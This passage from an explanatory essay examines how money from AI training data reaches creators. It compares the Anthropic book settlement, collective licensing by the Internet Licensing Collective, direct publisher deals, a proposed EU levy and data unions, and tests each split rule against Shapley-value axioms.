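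The total probably depended most on what Anthropic stood to lose at trial. US law lets a court award, without proof of loss, at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. This calculation hardly depends on what the books added to Claude. The payment of $3,000 per book is 30 times an equal share in the running example, even though contributors there divide the model's entire value.

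The Anthropic copyright settlement pays the same amount for every book, regardless of its length, popularity or usefulness for training. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per book for nearly 450,000 books. Payments began in the week of 23 November 2026. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first instalment is about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

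Self-published authors who own their rights keep the whole payment. For a traditionally published book, the author and publisher each get half by default. Claimants can propose a different split, and if they can't agree, a neutral court-appointed official can decide. Disputed books are paid in a later round. The Shapley value would also give two indispensable players half each, but the rule more likely comes from publishing custom.

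A fixed list of eligible books protects the fund against the copying problem, but it leaves out most of what Anthropic downloaded. The plaintiffs accused it of taking more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Many of those were duplicates or lacked the US copyright registration required for a claim. An unregistered novel earns its author nothing, even if it contributed as much to the model as a registered one.

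### A blanket licence with payment by use

On 12 November 2026, more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a non-profit that licenses its members' content jointly. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Yahoo is its first commercial customer. Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, a co-creator of the RSS web feed standard, founded the ILC under its earlier name, the RSL Collective.

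Yahoo pays a single fee for access to the members' content, which it uses in its AI search engine, Scout. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) reports that Leeds would not disclose the amount but said it depends on revenue. Leeds argues that a revenue-based fee lets new companies enter the market because they pay little until they earn something.

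The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers between 15 and 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Its estimate uses the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and an economic model based on scaling laws. In the developer game, unorganised contributors receive a/(1 + a) of the model's value, where a is the elasticity, so they would get 15 per cent if a were about 0.18 and 35 per cent if it were about 0.54. Those elasticities are conceivable, but the shares would have to cover all contributors, and publishers supply only some of the data. Publicly known licence fees are also far smaller than these shares.

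The ILC splits the money according to how much content Scout uses, how Scout uses it, and whether it credits the publisher (Guaglione's report, quoted in Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher may earn less when an AI product only checks a fact against an article than when the product displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press. Leeds compares the scheme to Spotify but adds that "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different".

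Payment by use can come close to the Shapley value when sources are interchangeable. Suppose ten publishers report the same election result and any one report is enough to answer a question. Each publisher's Shapley value is a tenth of what the answer is worth. If the search engine picks a report at random, each publisher also earns a tenth on average. But if the engine always picks the best-known newspaper, that newspaper gets the whole payment, although the answer would have been just as good without it.

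The RSL Collective has promised a share of search revenue, and its *Fair pay* also calls for royalties when a foundation model uses an article to generate a response. Paying for training in this way would require the kind of influence estimates that did poorly at high learning rates in Deng and colleagues' tests.

Several other schemes also pay by use:

- **Perplexity, advertising.** Publishers in this AI search company's programme get a percentage of the revenue from an advertisement when the accompanying answer cites one of their pages. Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue* puts the number of participating publishers at 20.
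- **Perplexity, subscriptions.** The company passes 80 per cent of user fees to participating publishers according to engagement, as PPC Land's *IAB Europe unveils framework for AI publisher compensation* describes.
- **Bria.** The News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, negotiated a template agreement with this AI company, which pays small publishers according to how often their content powers its responses. Digiday quotes the association's view that a template saves both sides many meetings.
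- **Google.** Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has been quietly expanding a scheme of its own, though some critics are sceptical.

Most publishers are still outside these arrangements or earn very little from them. In WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), a representative of the collective describes compensation for the vast majority of publishers as "effectively zero". The collective has an interest in saying this, but it did not get its first commercial licence until seven months later.

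### Collecting societies in Europe

European writers and musicians have societies that license their work jointly and share out the proceeds. The German music society GEMA introduced a licence for AI music companies in 2024, at 30 per cent of their net income. The Swedish society STIM followed in 2025 with a licence that requires software to trace generated songs back to the works used in training. STIM's licence comes closest to paying for contributions to training, but any errors in the tracing would make the payments inaccurate.

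These societies have long split money where nobody can measure individual contributions. Under its distribution rules, the UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS, 2024) multiplies a rate per minute by each writer's percentage of a script. A sole scriptwriter gets 100 per cent, and co-writers get equal shares unless they have agreed otherwise, so nobody has to establish who wrote the better scenes. The rules cover broadcasts and similar uses rather than AI training, but a society that received a large sum from a developer could easily apply the same approach.

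GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses text only with the owner's licence. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes the model's payment arrangement as a levy created by contract, and argues that the levy's financial base is too narrow. The developers with most of the revenue are the least likely to join voluntarily.

### Direct deals

Most known licensing money comes from deals between one developer and one large content owner. The amounts below come from *The Economics of AI Training Data*.

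| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | None |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | None |
| Wiley, an academic publisher | Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | $23 million | None |
| Freepik, an image library | Unnamed AI companies | About $6 million, at 2 to 4 cents an image | None |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book | Half to the author |
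| *Le Monde* | OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | 25% to journalists |
| Video makers | OpenAI and Meta | About $5 million, at $1 to $4 a minute | Paid directly |

The paper's count of 7 deals out of 24 that pay the original creators is imprecise. Its table marks eight, including the Anthropic settlement, which is not a licence. It marks several of the other 16 as unclear, partial or not applicable, and two of them are corporate acquisitions. A safer conclusion is that a minority of the known deals clearly pay creators. The sample is also limited to deals that became public. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes agreements between major AI companies and publishers as confidential. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public through its former chief executive, Roger Lynch, as Davies reported on 30 November 2026.

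*Le Monde*'s journalists got their 25 per cent through union pressure on their employer. The decisive bargain was between the creators and the intermediary, whereas in the developer game a union bargains with the developer. Copying this approach may be easier than forming a new data union, because many journalists already have a trade union and their newspaper cannot easily replace all of them. It would not help Reddit's users, who have neither an employment contract nor a union.

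The form of payment can also affect who benefits. News Corp receives part of its fee as credits for OpenAI's services. A publisher can use these credits to build products but not to pay reporters. The paper adds that publishers who build their systems around such credits find it costly to switch suppliers later.

Developers are increasingly buying something other than training data. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports on 99 deals logged by Rob Kelly, who sees training becoming less common in them. This would make sense if publishers have more leverage over today's news than over old articles. The trend also makes the prices of recent deals an increasingly poor guide to the value of training data.

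### Levies

A levy charges all developers by law and does not try to measure what each person contributed. The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy in 2026. In November, the European think tank Open Future published a more detailed proposal for discussion, developed in consultation with Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licensing cannot cover most of the content used to train models, and that it leaves out small rightholders and small developers.

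Under the proposal, any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of the resulting EU revenue into a single fund. This would apply wherever the company was based or trained the model. Doing research and releasing open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers that they could not sign away. Another fixed share would go to the "stewards" of public content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future does not specify the sizes of the shares.

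Suppose the $10 billion in the running example were annual revenue, all of it from the EU, and the levy were 5 per cent. The fund would receive $500 million. If a fifth went to stewards and authors were guaranteed half of the rest, stewards would get $100 million and authors at least $200 million. These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly a large fund shrinks when divided. Even the full $500 million would be only $5 for each of 100 million contributors.

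In return for paying, developers could train on any publicly available content, and its owners would lose their right to opt out. Owners could still put content behind a paywall and license it separately, and the proposal would not change the rules for AI search. Whether this is a good trade for contributors depends on what they could get otherwise. A union of all 100 million contributors with a one-in-ten chance of blocking an unlicensed model could also expect $5 per person, but no such union exists. Novelists and bloggers would probably gain from the levy, but the owner of a large public archive might lose if they could have got a good price by opting out.

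Developers would gain legal certainty, which may explain some of Mistral's support. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes statutory licences, in which a government sets the terms and the price, as "generally disfavored". Publishers strong enough to negotiate their own deals have good reason to dislike such licences, because they would have to accept the government's price.

The stewards' share addresses a gap in schemes based on copyright. A volunteer who writes an encyclopedia article under a free licence has improved the model but has no exclusive right to sell. Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* argues for a levy to support the people who produce, preserve and share knowledge. A working paper published by India's government in December 2025 also proposes compulsory payments linked to revenue, but according to Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, the money would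 go only to registered rightholders, through collecting societies.

### Who ends up with the money

Payments made in the name of creators often go to someone else. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examines this problem in an October 2026 paper, which is summarised in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament has described AI companies' infringements as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. But publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the copyright, so stronger copyright may increase their income without helping the people who made the works.

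Izyumenko distinguishes copyright from the right in international human rights law to benefit from one's own scientific, literary or artistic work. This human right belongs to authors, and a publisher doesn't acquire it by buying the copyright. Izyumenko also finds weaknesses in the usual remedies, including levies for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors addresses part of the criticism, but if legislators set that share at 5 per cent, most of the money could still go to intermediaries.

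The economist Joshua Gans, whose Shapley model the music publishers used at the Copyright Royalty Board, proposed in October 2026 to compensate only losses above a threshold, which bases payment on harm instead of contribution. An illustrator who lost most of her commissions to an image model could have a claim even if her drawings hardly affected the model, while a novelist whose sales held up would have none, however useful the novel was for training.

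A threshold of this kind would avoid millions of tiny payments and direct money to the people worst affected. It would also require evidence of what someone would have earned without AI, which is hard to establish because fashion and the wider economy also affect earnings. A model can displace some people by learning from other people's work, so it may be unclear which developer should pay. Compensation for losses is a form of insurance, and it does not determine how to divide the gains from a model that harms nobody.

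### Unions for personal data

People whose personal data trains a model usually get nothing, even when someone sells the data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists a three-year, $200 million deal for anonymised patient and genetic records held by the medical company Tempus, with no payment to patients. If 100 million Reddit users equally split the $60 million that Google pays Reddit each year, each would receive 60 cents a year.

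The same paper describes data unions as an early-stage experiment. Anna Kazlauskas, who co-wrote it, also co-founded Vana, which has tried to build one. In 2024 Vana invited Reddit users to request copies of their own data, pool them and vote on whether to license the collection to AI companies. About 141,000 people signed up, but only about 21,000 uploaded their full data. At 60 cents each, a proportional share of Google's fee for everyone who signed up would total about $85,000 a year before costs. The union would also have had to compete with Reddit, which could still sell the same posts.

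An earlier start-up, Datacoup, offered people $8 a month in 2014 for access to their card transactions and social media accounts. It bought from individuals rather than bargaining for them as a group, and it later closed. Its offer was far higher than 60 cents a year, partly because card records are private and few other sellers have them. But start-ups trying to grow often pay more for data than they can recover from customers, so the offer is weak evidence of a lasting market price.

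Other unions for personal data would often face the same competition from the platforms that hold their members' records. A union of patients with a rare disease might do better if their hospital couldn't sell the records without them.

### The split rules and the axioms

None of the large payments so far depends on a measured contribution to training. The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for each book. HarperCollins and the buyers of video pay by volume. The ILC and Perplexity pay by later use. A levy would pay by category, and the collecting societies would then apply their own rules.

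| Split rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum per book | Yes, after costs | Yes, among books on the list | No |
| Price per book, image or minute | No, the price determines the total | Yes, for equal volume | No |
| Share of a pool by use | Yes, after costs | Yes, for equal recorded use | Yes for answers, not for training |
| Levy with fixed shares | Yes, after costs | No, legal status matters | No |

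Efficiency, which requires paying out the whole pool, is easy to satisfy once the pool is fixed, because any leftover money can go to the members. The null player axiom, which gives nothing to a contributor who adds no value, is harder to satisfy. Under payment by use, a publisher whose articles never appear in an answer gets nothing, which is correct only if the pool pays for search results and not for training.

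Additivity depends on whether the collective pools its customers' fees or divides each fee separately. Suppose two customers of a search engine each pay $10 a month. One asks a single question, which the engine answers from a local newspaper. The other asks 99 questions, all of which the engine answers from a national newspaper. If the collective pools the $20 and divides it by total use, the local newspaper gets 20 cents and the national one gets $19.80. If it divides each customer's fee separately, each newspaper gets $10.

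If each customer would cancel without their newspaper, each newspaper's Shapley value is also $10. The pooled calculation violates additivity, because the payments for two customers together differ from the sum of the payments for each. It also favours publishers whose readers ask many questions over those whose readers pay the same fee but ask few. Local and specialist publishers should therefore care about the choice of calculation at least as much as about the weight the collective gives to a citation.

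### Costs and minimum payments

The Anthropic settlement can afford a claims website, individual notices and a dispute procedure because it pays about $3,000 per book. Smaller payments cannot cover that much administration. Identity checks alone, at $5 per person, would consume the entire $500 million from the hypothetical levy. The levy avoids this by paying societies and institutions, but people who belong to no society may then get nothing.

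Joint licences have costs too. Digiday reported in 2025 that the RSL Collective would keep part of the royalties to cover its running costs, and that its payment model would probably combine a percentage of revenue with "some minimum thresholds", as Spotify's and Apple's do. Spotify pays recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous year. Such a rule can save more in administrative costs than any one musician loses in royalties.

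A minimum payment can still have a large effect on a collective with many small members. Suppose a fee of $10 million leaves $9 million after costs, and 100 of the ILC's 3,000 members account for 80 per cent of the use. The other 2,900 would share $1.8 million, an average of about $620 each. If 1,000 of them earned $40 each and the minimum payment were $50, the collective would withhold $40,000 from them and could give it to the larger members.

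If a fund had 100 million equal contributors, a minimum payout could leave all of them unpaid. If each were owed $5 a year and the minimum were $10, nobody would be paid in the first year. The fund could carry the balances forward and pay everyone after two years, but it would have to keep accounts for 100 million people in the meantime.
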